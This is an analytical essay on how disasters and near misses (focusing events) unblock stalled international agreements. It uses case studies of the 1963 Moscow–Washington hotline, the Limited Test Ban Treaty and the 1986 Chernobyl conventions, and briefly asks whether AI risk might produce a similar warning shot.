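# Focusing events and international cooperation: when disasters produce agreements, and whether AI would give a survivable warning

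## How a shock can move a stalled agreement

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that draws attention to a problem and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills, terrorist attacks and reactor accidents have all been focusing events. Political scientists coined the term to help explain why legislatures take up some problems and not others, but something similar happens between states. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. In both cases, the ideas had circulated for years without producing an agreement.

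Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout across Europe. The missile crisis was a near miss, an event that could have been a catastrophe but did little or none of the potential damage. Either kind of event can be a warning shot, one that reveals a much larger future danger and leaves people able to respond. Some people who expect advanced AI to become dangerous hope for a warning shot early enough for governments to act before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or reverse a catastrophe. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on how shocks have worked in other fields.

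### Why agreements stall

It is odd that governments need a disaster before they sign an agreement that would leave all of them better off. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) instead asked why cooperation lasts if conflict is the rule in world politics.

Agreements stall largely because each state fears the other will cheat. Suppose that restraint sets a state back 2 units and benefits its rival by 3. If both states hold back, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 2 and its rival gains 3. Each state therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and neither gains anything. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Inspection can solve this problem, because a state that can detect cheating can respond to it. But governments dislike inspection because an inspector who can confirm that a building holds no missiles also learns what else is in it.

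Governments also disagree about the risk itself. A government that thinks the danger is remote sees only the burdens of an agreement, and the countries with most to lose from a rule have an incentive to judge the evidence weak. Another obstacle is linkage, in which negotiators tie small steps to large ones, either to use the small step as leverage or because they fear that a modest success will reduce pressure for the larger one. A dispute about disarmament or liability can therefore delay a hotline or a duty to report accidents for years. Much depends on whether a proposal is a separable measure, meaning one that the parties can agree on without settling the larger dispute.

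### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of how an event breaks such a deadlock comes from John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States. Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three largely independent streams. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and what officials believe the national mood to be. Change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a workable proposal and political will are present together. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

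In Kingdon's terms, a disaster belongs to the problem stream and can "bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, restates Kingdon's point that such events draw on ideas that already exist and can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new policy alone. It therefore helps to have a ready text, meaning a draft, guideline or proposal written before the event that negotiators can turn into an agreement afterwards.

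Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as well as disasters, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more narrowly. Under his 1997 definition, as reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and the event becomes "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". When that last condition holds, officials and industries have no time to prepare their version of events. The definition excludes a good deal, including COVID-19. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it was not sudden in the relevant sense, had no single location, and was familiar to US health officials before most of the public had heard of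 it.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that they produced different kinds of politics. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and pictures of oiled wildlife ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. It did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and opinion on nuclear power had already hardened. The nuclear industry also went before Congress to argue that its layers of safety systems had worked, whereas oil companies avoided Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

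Earthquakes and hurricanes make a sharper comparison, since both destroy buildings on a large scale. One California earthquake after another led to new laws, and a national programme to reduce earthquake damage followed in 1977. The equivalent programme for wind did not come until 2004, and Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with a comparable influence on state policy. Part of the reason is that forecasters can see a hurricane coming, so people learn to evacuate rather than rebuild. But a large community of engineers and seismologists also wanted a national earthquake programme and kept pressing for one between disasters, while the equivalent community for hurricanes was small.

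Birkland now thinks that a focusing event first widens the argument about its causes, though he once assumed that it narrowed the argument by bringing those causes into focus. The *Exxon Valdez* spill could be blamed on lax regulation, an inattentive crew, or a country that burns too much oil, and each explanation suits somebody's existing proposal. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event to the satisfaction of those who must act, is therefore political as well as technical. Birkland suggests that complete clarity might not even help, because compromise needs some room for interpretation and a side that sees exactly what it stands to lose will hold to its position.

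The argument narrows again as time passes, which favours defenders of the status quo. Advocates of change must push their proposals while alarm lasts, while their opponents can call for careful study and wait. Birkland looked for an event's effects within two years, though some fade much sooner. Repeated events can help advocates. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed brought up aviation accidents only in 1979, after air disasters in late 1978 and 1979. Later research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues also suggests that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience rather than after a single event.

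### With no government above the parties

Both theories are based mainly on domestic policy in the United States, and they need adjusting before they apply to treaties. A majority in a legislature can outvote its opponents, and courts can then enforce the result. A majority of states usually cannot bind the rest this way, so a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it. If that government owns the reactors or missiles in question, the treaty may achieve little. Several governments must therefore have the political will to act at the same time, though each has its own political calendar and its own interpretation of what happened.

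Research on how wars end is a closer fit. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that enemies start to negotiate seriously when both believe they are in a painful stalemate and both see a possible way out. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe is not essential, but it helps by setting a deadline or showing how much worse things could get. The parties then take up proposals that "usually have been in the air for a long time", which is nearly what Kingdon observed about legislatures. Zartman treats this ripeness as necessary but not sufficient, because someone must still act on the opportunity, and failing to do so often makes it pass faster.

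In this account, the parties themselves must feel that they are at an impasse, however much evidence of one outsiders can see. An expected catastrophe can be enough to make them negotiate. Zartman cites the South African negotiations of 1990 to 1994, which both sides entered because of a catastrophe they saw coming rather than casualties they had already suffered. This is an encouraging precedent for acting on a warning, though the two sides were already in open conflict and knew what they were afraid of.

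Zartman describes the change as a shift in the parties' minds from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose a near miss persuades both states that they will each lose 5 if they carry on unrestrained. The table gives the result for one state, using made-up numbers.

| Who holds back | Before the shock | After it, if restraint by one side averts the disaster | After it, if only restraint by both averts it |
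| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Only this state | −2 | −2 | −7 |
| Neither | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The middle case is a game of chicken. A state now does better by holding back alone, at −2, than if neither state holds back, so flat refusal is no longer safe. Each would still rather the other held back, though, and the two may bargain hard over who does. In the last column, a state no longer gains by cheating on a partner who complies, since cheating yields −2 and complying yields 1. But a state that holds back alone does worst of all, so each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. The shock has made both sides want an agreement, but fear alone does not create that trust, and the problem of inspection remains.

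### What a shock can alter, and how far it reaches

A shock could most obviously move a stalled agreement by changing beliefs about the risk, but it changes them only if it provides new information. Birkland notes that where accidents are common, another one teaches specialists little. It may instead create public pressure that forces leaders to be seen acting on what their experts had already told them. This pressure varies across countries, and a government that controls its press may face less of it.

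A shock can also make refusing an agreement more damaging to those who refuse. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, recount an argument by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen that a full-blown crisis may help a reform succeed. In their model, rival groups each hold out in the hope that the other will bear the burden of reform, and a crisis makes holding out more damaging. The same could be true of states that block a safety rule, particularly if the next accident would then look like their fault. Finally, leaders in a hurry may accept a partial step, separable from the larger agreement, that they had held back as a bargaining chip. But a quick partial success can also reduce the alarm that the larger agreement would have needed.

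Shocks draw attention more reliably than they produce agreement, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Any agreement reached may also fail to address the cause. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven laws that the US Congress enacted in response to COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020. These laws paid for relief, testing and care, but none set out to prevent the next pandemic. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, measures it had the power to enact. Mandates similarly limit which proposals international organisations can adopt.

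A binding agreement creates legal duties for states, unlike a declaration, guideline or voluntary commitment, but many such agreements bind a country only once it has ratified them at home. By then the alarm may have faded or turned into opposition to the agreement. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, warns that a shock may affect an existing arrangement differently from a new one. His example is the treaty on northern fur seals. The seal population fell sharply in the 1980s, and many animal-rights advocates thought the treaty inadequate. According to a common view that Young reports, this is why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty.

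Compliance comes last and gets the least publicity. In a survey of research on international environmental regimes, Levy, Young and Zürn treat how states form regimes separately from what makes regimes effective, and domestic experience suggests they are right to. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) traces decades of American laws meant to reduce the damage from natural disasters before they strike. Congress accepted the principle and repeatedly wrote it into law. But from 1988 to mid-1996, spending on such measures under the main programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, and Birkland concludes that officials had not changed their behaviour.

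### Five questions for each case

Five questions help compare cases as different as a missile crisis and a bank failure. First, what was on the table before the event? If a text was ready, that suggests the shock freed a stalled agreement; if not, negotiators had to draft a new one. Second, what did the event change: beliefs, pressure, the consequences of refusing, or the willingness to take a partial step? Third, how long after the event was the agreement adopted, and how long after the event did it enter into force? Fourth, what did the parties leave out? The omissions often show which of the old obstacles remained. Fifth, did states do what the agreement required when doing so meant making sacrifices?

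An agreement that follows a shock may have been coming anyway, in which case the shock changed its date and perhaps little else. Famous examples also mislead, because people remember the disasters that produced treaties and forget the ones that did not. Studies of larger samples give mixed support to claims about crises and reform, and Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues (2017), in *Policies in Hard Times*, call the idea that financial crises bring structural reform "unfounded in the data".

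The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland cites, found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974. They concluded that the industry's prospects had, for practical purposes, collapsed with it. This was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe killed the industry. The mistake is easy to make because orders for new plants did decline in the years around the accident.

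## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Moscow–Washington hotline

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. For several days nuclear war looked possible. The crisis frightened the public as well as officials, unlike near misses that governments kept secret. It ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

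Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained mainly by letter, and the letters were slow to arrive. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) sketched a settlement in which he would send no more arms to Cuba and Kennedy would promise not to invade. A messenger delivered the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate and cable it, and the full text reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours after delivery.

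Before Kennedy had answered, a second, harsher message arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Moscow had broadcast this one on the radio because, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020), diplomatic channels would have taken too long. Kennedy's advisers now had two contradictory letters and could only guess which reflected Soviet intentions. Kennedy answered the first, and sent his reply to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*). The next day Khrushchev accepted by radio. Kennedy replied before the official text had arrived, and wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

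Slow communication was only part of the problem. Khrushchev had earlier assured Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, and Simon and Simon argue that this deception had undermined trust in every existing channel between them. Faster messages would not have helped Kennedy decide whether to believe them.

### An idea that both governments already had

Proposals for a direct link were several years old by then. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) dates the first unsuccessful attempt to 1958, the year a Geneva conference of experts on preventing surprise attack ended without conclusive results. Two advocates of the link, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, were what Kingdon would have called policy entrepreneurs. Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy, was one of several people who came up with the idea. He gave *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller about an accidental nuclear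 war, some of the credit for making governments see the point of it. Gorkin, who edited the American magazine *Parade*, pressed the idea on both presidential candidates in 1960 and on Khrushchev when he visited the United States.

Proposals for a direct link between Moscow and Washington met resistance inside the US government. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, proposed one, but others in the department and the armed forces objected. A presidential task force also recommended a link in 1961, but *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* (Parks, 2023) reports that neither the military nor the State Department would approve it.

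The proposal got further in the draft treaties at Geneva, where the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee was discussing American and Soviet plans for "general and complete disarmament", meaning the abolition of nearly all armed forces. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet draft of 15 March 1962 contained no such measure. The United States submitted a draft treaty outline on 18 April that included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General, and on 16 July Soviet negotiators amended their draft to include better communications between the same people. Both sides therefore had the measure in their drafts three months before the crisis, but they could not adopt it because the Soviet version was inseparable from a disarmament programme on which they were far from agreeing.

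Kennedy did not treat the direct line as urgent either. A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked him whether he was making progress towards a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he had not done that, and that communications were not the problem at present: "We understand each other, but we differ." Three months later, during the missile crisis, he had to wait half a day for a letter from Khrushchev to reach him.

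On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures, including communication links between capitals, that governments could adopt together or separately. The option of adopting the link separately removed the obstacle to agreement, and the Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

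The crisis therefore made both leaderships care about an idea they already had, and made them willing to accept it on its own. The evidence is better for the American side, where the president's own words show the change. For the Soviet side, Miller cites the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. Willrich recalled that the Soviet acceptance surprised Washington, where officials attributed it to the missile crisis. Those officials were well placed, but they were guessing at the other side's reasons. Western writers had little other evidence for a long time. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes a Harvard conference in 1987 as the first to bring knowledgeable Soviet participants together with American scholars and veterans of the crisis.

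Negotiators also had less text ready than the dates suggest. The 1962 drafts covered the link in only a phrase or two, so the agreement and its technical annex had to be written in the eleven weeks after Soviet acceptance.

### What they agreed, and why it was easy

The hotline used teletypes, machines that send and print text, and was never a telephone line. Time magazine reported in 1963 that Kennedy preferred a teletype because he thought a few heated words by phone might lead to war. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding*, a telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and took over if the cable failed. A Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each later cut the cable by accident.

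Each government sent messages in its own language and gave the other four sets of printing and transmitting machines. The Soviet Union bought encoding machines from the United States. Each side prepared the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages and handed them over through the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive ciphers. The Soviet Union paid the rent on the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid it on the line from Washington to London, and they split the rent on the stretch in between equally.

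The hotline agreement dealt with matters as small as who would pay for the cable to Helsinki, and its modest scope explains much of its success. The cost was trivial for either government. The agreement needed no inspections, because operators sent test messages every hour and each side could see whether the line worked. Neither side gained a military advantage. Cheating, the main obstacle to arms control, was hardly a concern, because a government that let the line fail would lose the use of it too. Schelling and others had therefore found a measure that avoided the prisoner's dilemma, because two enemies could want it for the same reason.

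The memorandum also took effect on signature, so there was no ratification for domestic opponents to delay. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party attacked the Kennedy administration for opening a hotline with a "sworn enemy" before opening one with a friend.

The hotline agreement left out broader measures that the United States had been proposing for two years: advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and exchanges of military missions. These would have told each side more about the other's forces. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the link "a limited but practical step" and hoped that agreement on broader measures would follow. Some agreements did follow, but slowly. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, in 1972 they signed an agreement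 on incidents at sea, and in 1987 they set up permanent centres in both capitals to exchange information. Miller quotes Schelling, who was disappointed in 1984 that the hotline had not started "a proliferation of preparatory measures for calming crises".

A separable measure does not bring the difficult issues any closer to agreement. Its value on its own depends on what it does when someone needs it.

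### Reassurance and threats in 1967

The first substantive message came over the line at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Israel had gone to war that morning with Egypt, a Soviet ally, and fighting soon spread to Jordan and Syria. In the message, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting. Simon and Simon count nineteen messages between the two men over the next six days (Miller counts twenty).

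At first the hotline worked as its designers had hoped. Egypt accused the United States of taking part in the attack, and Johnson denied it to Kosygin over the hotline. When the Egyptian ambassador repeated the charge, Kosygin rejected it, partly because Soviet intelligence had seen no sign of American involvement and partly because Johnson had given his personal assurance. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American naval vessel, the USS *Liberty*, and Washington at first thought Egypt was the more likely attacker. In a session published in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, an American official told senators that the administration had used the hotline to alert Moscow to its plans to defend the ship, and then to report that Israel was the attacker and that the United States had called off its response. Kosygin passed Johnson's assurances on to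 Egypt.

Two days later, with Israel still advancing in Syria despite UN ceasefire resolutions, Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take "whatever steps are necessary, including military" if the fighting did not stop within hours. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes a meeting in which Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to make sure that it really contained the word "military". The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows that Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m. and Johnson had it by 9:05. The ultimatum reached him within seventeen minutes, compared with the earlier delay of eleven and a half hours.

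Johnson sent a calm reply over the hotline and ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline briefly made the crisis worse. Simon and Simon view it more favourably, because they think using the line tells the other leader that this message, at least, is sincere. They also point out that Kosygin dropped the threats once Johnson had answered. But by that afternoon Israel had taken the Golan Heights from Syria and was ready to stop, so the danger might have passed whatever the two leaders wrote.

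Later leaders used the line both ways as well. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to Moscow, as he put it, "to keep up the pressure". In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, eight of the thirty messages between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev went by hotline, even though ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. This lends some support to Simon and Simon's view that leaders valued the line for more than its speed. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (Egilsson, 2006) suggests a less flattering reason for the popularity of hotlines in general, the prestige they bring to governments that have them.

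### How much of the test ban was due to the crisis

On 5 August 1963, six weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. People often treat the treaty as the main achievement of the missile crisis, and the correspondence partly supports this view. In the letter that ended the crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they should give priority to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban".

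That effort, however, had begun before the crisis. The powers had been negotiating since 1958, and Khrushchev's letter of 28 September 1962, a month before the crisis, discussed an American suggestion to aim for an agreement by 1 January 1963. Disagreement over inspection was holding up the talks. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but the seismic waves from an underground explosion are easy to confuse with an earthquake's. The United States therefore insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, which Soviet leaders called spying. *Highlights from President Kennedy's press conference* (1962) records Kennedy describing a "basic difference" over inspection as early as March 1962. In July he told reporters that new measurements made him more hopeful about telling tests from earthquakes at a distance,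 but that the United States was not yet ready to give up inspection on Soviet soil.

If the crisis had created trust, the two countries should have been able to agree on inspections to verify a ban on underground tests. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. American negotiators first wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven, but the two sides got no closer. In July 1963 they met in Moscow and negotiated a treaty that avoided the problem. Three days into the talks, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that they might end testing at least where "on-the-ground inspection is not required for reasonable security". The treaty therefore did not cover underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than a quarter of a century.

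This partial ban also predated the crisis. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft in Geneva in August 1962, with no inspection clause, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The treaty was therefore closer to a finished text when the crisis began than the hotline agreement was. Fear of another such crisis plausibly helps explain why Khrushchev accepted in the summer of 1963 what he had refused a year earlier. Simon and Simon add that each leader had watched the other carry out the Cuban settlement, which Khrushchev had described as a test of whether they could trust each other elsewhere.

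But historians of the treaty usually give other reasons too. Protests against radioactive fallout had been growing since the 1950s. Both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become an open split, which gave him more reason to seek an understanding with Washington and a treaty that would embarrass China over its nuclear programme. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward and made it easier for both leaders to defend at home. It is much harder to argue that there would have been no partial ban without the crisis, and the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspection.

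### The missiles that followed

Neither agreement removed any weapons. In 1962 the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles, and the United States had several times as many. By 1972, when the two governments first agreed to freeze their numbers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for such missiles in service or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders also learned from Cuba never again to face the United States from a position of weakness. The best-known evidence is a remark that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly made to the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis, to the effect that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again. This is weak evidence for a claim about a decade of military spending, because it is a single remark reported by the American side.

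The dates of the weapons programmes are more mixed evidence. Soviet leaders authorised the heavy R-36 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the lighter UR-100, which they later built in the largest numbers, in March 1963, five months after it. Moscow already had reason to want parity, because American officials had announced in 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up the difference cheaply. On this reading, the crisis ruled out the cheaper option and strengthened the case for building intercontinental missiles, which the Soviet Union had already begun to do.

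A government can conclude from the same fright that it needs both a reliable way to talk to its enemy and more missiles. The hotline agreement followed within months because the line was inexpensive and both sides could see the need for it. Building missiles required no agreement, and it continued after both leaders were gone. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, with his handling of Cuba among their complaints.

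## Chernobyl and the 1986 nuclear accident conventions

The treaties that followed the Chernobyl accident were meant to make a government report bad news it might prefer to keep quiet. This was harder than setting up the hotline, which connected two governments that both wanted to be able to talk.

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could briefly supply electricity if the plant lost power. They had switched off some safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction. The power surged, two explosions destroyed the reactor, and the burning core sent radioactive gas and dust high into the air.

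The Soviet government at first told nobody abroad. On 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff suspected a leak at their own plant before Swedish officials concluded that the material was coming from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening in a few sentences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear energy, received no official notice for two days, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

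Governments then moved fast. Australia pressed for negotiations in early May, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for safe nuclear power. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping a country that has had one. The board's report, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that experts from 62 states wrote both drafts between 21 July and 15 August. A special conference of IAEA members adopted the texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987.

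The drafters made entry into force easy by requiring the consent of only three states for each treaty and letting a state consent by signing. The official text of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that three states consented this way on the first day. Argentina's expert complained that a government might bind itself by signing and saying nothing more. The United States also signed on the first day but did not ratify until 1988.

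### Had anyone refused a treaty before?

By 1986, governments had been discussing assistance after nuclear accidents for more than twenty years. In 1963, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA. Work on an agreement open to all countries followed, but the IAEA gave it up as unattainable (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period*, 2006). In 1967, the IAEA instead circulated model agreements that countries could adapt. Some European countries also signed agreements with one another from 1977 (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*).

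In 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the United States proposed a treaty on the terms of emergency assistance. GAO's *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985) explains why American officials thought the legal details mattered. Foreign engineers might be sued if their advice during an accident turned out badly, and local authorities might tax or seize a foreign team's equipment. Unless governments settled such questions in advance, they could lose time arguing about them during an emergency. In 1982, 44 of 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident.

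Some European governments doubted that a treaty was necessary. Other governments worried about liability, or thought a treaty would intrude on matters they considered their own business, such as safety regulation. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that the IAEA convene a group to "prepare an international convention", but the resolution the board adopted in February 1982 asked the group only to study the most appropriate means of responding. The experts who met that summer recommended guidelines instead, arguing that a treaty could take a long time. In May 1985, less than a year before Chernobyl, the State Department told GAO that it saw no prospect of an imminent change. It also opposed any new American effort to negotiate a treaty, because the United States could insist on the guidelines whenever a country asked it for help.

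"Stalled" is therefore a fair description of the assistance treaty, although its main sponsor had stopped pushing for it by 1985. It fits the notification treaty less well, because few governments seem to have asked for a worldwide duty to report accidents, and so few had had the chance to refuse one. At the 1986 talks the American expert spoke as if the 1981 proposal had covered both subjects, but GAO describes it as being about assistance. The State Department still listed whether a country had any duty to report an accident as an open legal question.

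By 1984 the Soviet Union had accepted a need to report large radioactive releases to its allies. A collection of agreements published by the IAEA includes criteria from that year for how large a release had to be before members of the Soviet bloc's economic organisation were required to inform one another.

Chernobyl weakened the argument that reactor accidents were a domestic matter, and it gave both the Soviet Union and Western governments a reason to want a quick agreement. The European Parliament condemned the Soviet delay, but criticism eased once the Soviet government promised a full account of the accident, which it gave at an IAEA meeting in August. Western governments with nuclear industries needed to reassure frightened voters. Italy's expert told the other delegates that his government would find it difficult, and unwise, to keep developing nuclear power without public support.

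### What a ready text did

The IAEA had published two sets of voluntary guidelines shortly before the accident. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) covered assistance, and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) covered reporting accidents to neighbours. The 1986 treaties adopted much of their content.

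| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When to report | When a release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test, in nearly the same words |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states that have made an arrangement | The IAEA and any state that may be affected |
| What to report | The facility, time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures | Much the same list, with the cause and the quantity of material added |
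| Joint planning | Shared plans, exercises and compatible measurements | Left to separate agreements between states |
| Who directs foreign helpers | The country that asked for them | The same |
| Who pays | The country that asked, unless the parties agree otherwise | The same by default, with special regard for developing countries |
| Claims against helpers | The country that asked takes responsibility | The same, except for wilful misconduct, and states may opt out |
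| Legal force | None | Binding, with arbitration or the International Court of Justice for disputes unless a state opts out |

The new elements were mainly the legal duty, its worldwide reach and the IAEA's role. Under the notification convention, the IAEA must pass a report on to its members and any other state that may be affected. States that join the assistance convention must tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend. A state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can give any, but it may refuse.

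The Chernobyl conventions are a clear example of how having a text ready helps governments agree quickly. Engineers and lawyers had already agreed on what a report should contain and who should command a foreign team. IAEA staff prepared draft treaties for the July meeting, so delegates could spend most of their four weeks on the points in dispute. Australia's expert called these drafts invaluable. In 1982 experts had expected a treaty to take a long time, and they may have been right about one that governments did not much want and nobody had begun to write.

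A ready text can also carry over weaknesses. The 1985 guidelines offered neighbouring countries a framework and left each pair or group of neighbours to settle the details. The phrase about radiological safety significance was a general principle, followed by a more practical rule. If a plant had alerted the authorities around it, and its emergency planning zone extended across a border, the country on the other side should be told at once.

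The treaty's drafters kept the general phrase but omitted the practical rule and put nothing more precise in its place. The rule would not have helped Sweden, since planning zones usually extend tens of kilometres at most.

### Who decides whether an accident counts

The notification convention requires a state to report an accident "forthwith", giving its time, nature and location, and then to supply and update the details. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be significant for safety in another state. The state that had the accident makes that judgement first, without any set criteria.

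Several delegations saw the difficulty at the time. According to the IAEA record of the last session, the Dutch expert pointed out that the text let the country responsible decide what counted as significant and how likely it was that another country would be affected. The Swiss expert recalled that European governments had applied the same radiation limits in very different ways after Chernobyl.

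The day before the talks ended, Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed an additional trigger that outsiders could check more easily. A state would also have to report any accident that had led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Some delegates objected that this went beyond the board's instructions, and the proposal failed. Italy reserved its position on the scope of the treaty.

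The US State Department defended the vague wording, telling GAO that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data and that a precise definition could discourage prompt reporting. This argument has some merit, because a government could use the need to establish whether an accident had crossed the threshold as an excuse to wait. But letting governments interpret the threshold themselves also gives them an excuse, and France and Italy feared that the convention would permit the same sort of delay as in April 1986.

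The drafters also dropped an article that would have required affected countries to send the IAEA their own measurements of contamination. Some delegates had worried that information from two sources would overlap. Argentina's expert considered the article vital because it would have let other countries track the radioactive cloud and take precautions. The world had learned of Chernobyl from measurements in Sweden, not from the Soviet Union.

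The longest argument was about nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear accident. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. He argued that accidents with weapons posed too small a hazard to the public to justify detailed obligations, and he cited national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

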